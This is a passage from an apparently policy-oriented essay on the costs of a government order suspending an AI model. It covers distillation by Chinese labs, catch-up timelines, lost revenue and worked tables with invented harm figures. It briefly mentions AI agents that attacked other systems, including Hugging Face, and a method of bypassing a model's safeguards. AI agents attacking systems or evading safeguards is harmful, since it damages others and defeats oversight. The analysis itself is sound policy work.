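A laboratory that copies its rivals still needs its own computing power. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%. Copying a rival's research methods also takes time, because even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they do a good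 deal of their own research.

Several other accounts support the view that Chinese laboratories would keep advancing. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheap, and could pay Chinese experts to write the training data instead. He says the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. The think tank CNAS (2026) is more worried about distillation, but says that each generation of copied models gives China lasting gains. Those gains would remain if the supply of new American models stopped.

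Combining two of these guesses gives a very rough estimate. If distillation is worth a threefold increase in computing power, then on Parrack's figures a Chinese laboratory that lost access to distillation would work at a little over half its former speed. If it started seven months behind an American laboratory that had stopped, it would need about a year to catch up. Gan's example at the start, with a rival six months behind, also gave 12 months.

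Recent restrictions may provide some evidence. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But a longer lag would not show how much was due to losing access to American models' answers, because both restrictions are tightening at once.

The effect of leakage also depends on what the order halts. If the government halts training but leaves models on sale, foreign laboratories can keep learning from the latest American model until they match it. If it halts sales and lets training continue, foreign laboratories lose that source and the American lead may grow, but frontier research hardly slows.

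### Days, months or a year

A suspension lasting a few days would have very different effects from one lasting a year. The table uses the earlier examples of switching times and company sales, and assumes that foreign laboratories start seven months behind and don't slow down.

| | 5 days | 30 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has reason to switch | People who need only a new account | Small companies too | Most regulated companies too |
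| Sales lost by a company earning $100 million a month | $17 million | $100 million | $1.2 billion |
| Share of the technical lead lost if training stops | 2% | 14% | All of it |

The lost sales exclude customers who never return, and doubling the length of a suspension would probably more than double their number. After five days, few businesses would have signed with another provider. After a year, the insurer in the earlier example would have rebuilt its customer-service agent on a foreign model and would have to pay to migrate again if it came back. The suspended model would also be out of date. Foreign providers could have spent a year's additional revenue on chips and research, which would make them harder to displace.

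A year-long suspension would also let Chinese laboratories roughly catch up with the United States, even if they slowed to about half speed. If they didn't slow at all, they would be five months ahead by the end.

The purposes that leakage threatens most also need the longest suspensions. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the known method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and a government might need only days to find out which company's agents were attacking other systems. Reducing a hospital's dependence on AI could take years, as could the safety research that a pause in training is supposed to allow.

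### Lost oversight and time for repairs

The home government also loses oversight of use that moves abroad, and there may be no records of how a model is used on someone's own server. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running on downloaded weights, investigators might never have found out who was responsible.

Supporters of a suspension can reply that the time for repairs is worth some loss of oversight. Suppose a domestic model causes $10,000 of harm per unit of use, and its developer needs two months to lower that to $2,000. Customers use 100 units a month. During a two-month suspension, 70 of those units move abroad, and 20 stay there afterwards.

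| Invented figures | Foreign harm of $5,000 per unit | Foreign harm of $12,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during the repair, without an order | $2 million | $2 million |
| Harm during the repair, with an order | $700,000 | $1.68 million |
| Initial gain from the order | $1.3 million | $320,000 |
| Extra harm each month from users who stay abroad | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Time until the extra harm cancels the gain | About 22 months | Less than 2 months |

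If the foreign model is more dangerous than the domestic one, users who stay with it after the suspension soon cancel the safety benefit, because they don't use the repaired domestic model. A government would then have a strong reason to bring them back, for instance by keeping border measures in place for a while after the suspension ends.

The comparison assumes that the developer would repair the model just as quickly while still selling it. If the repair would have taken six months without the order, the order would produce a net gain of $2.72 million by the end of the sixth month, even with the more dangerous foreign model. Continued use by those who stayed with the foreign provider would take more than another year to cancel that gain.

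The time could also go to work that the developer can't do alone. Parrack wants laboratories to use a slower pace to protect their models from foreign spies, since a country that steals the weights can erase a lead overnight. A commenter on the 2023 post *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules that reduced the risk afterwards. He also warned that stopping alone gives an advantage to "the least responsible actors".

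Existing laws give little guidance on how to use this time. Perez finds that they contain almost no provision for a staged return conditional on evidence, which is how the June suspension ended. A government that counts on a repair to justify the leakage would therefore have to specify in the order what the developers must fix and how it will test the result.
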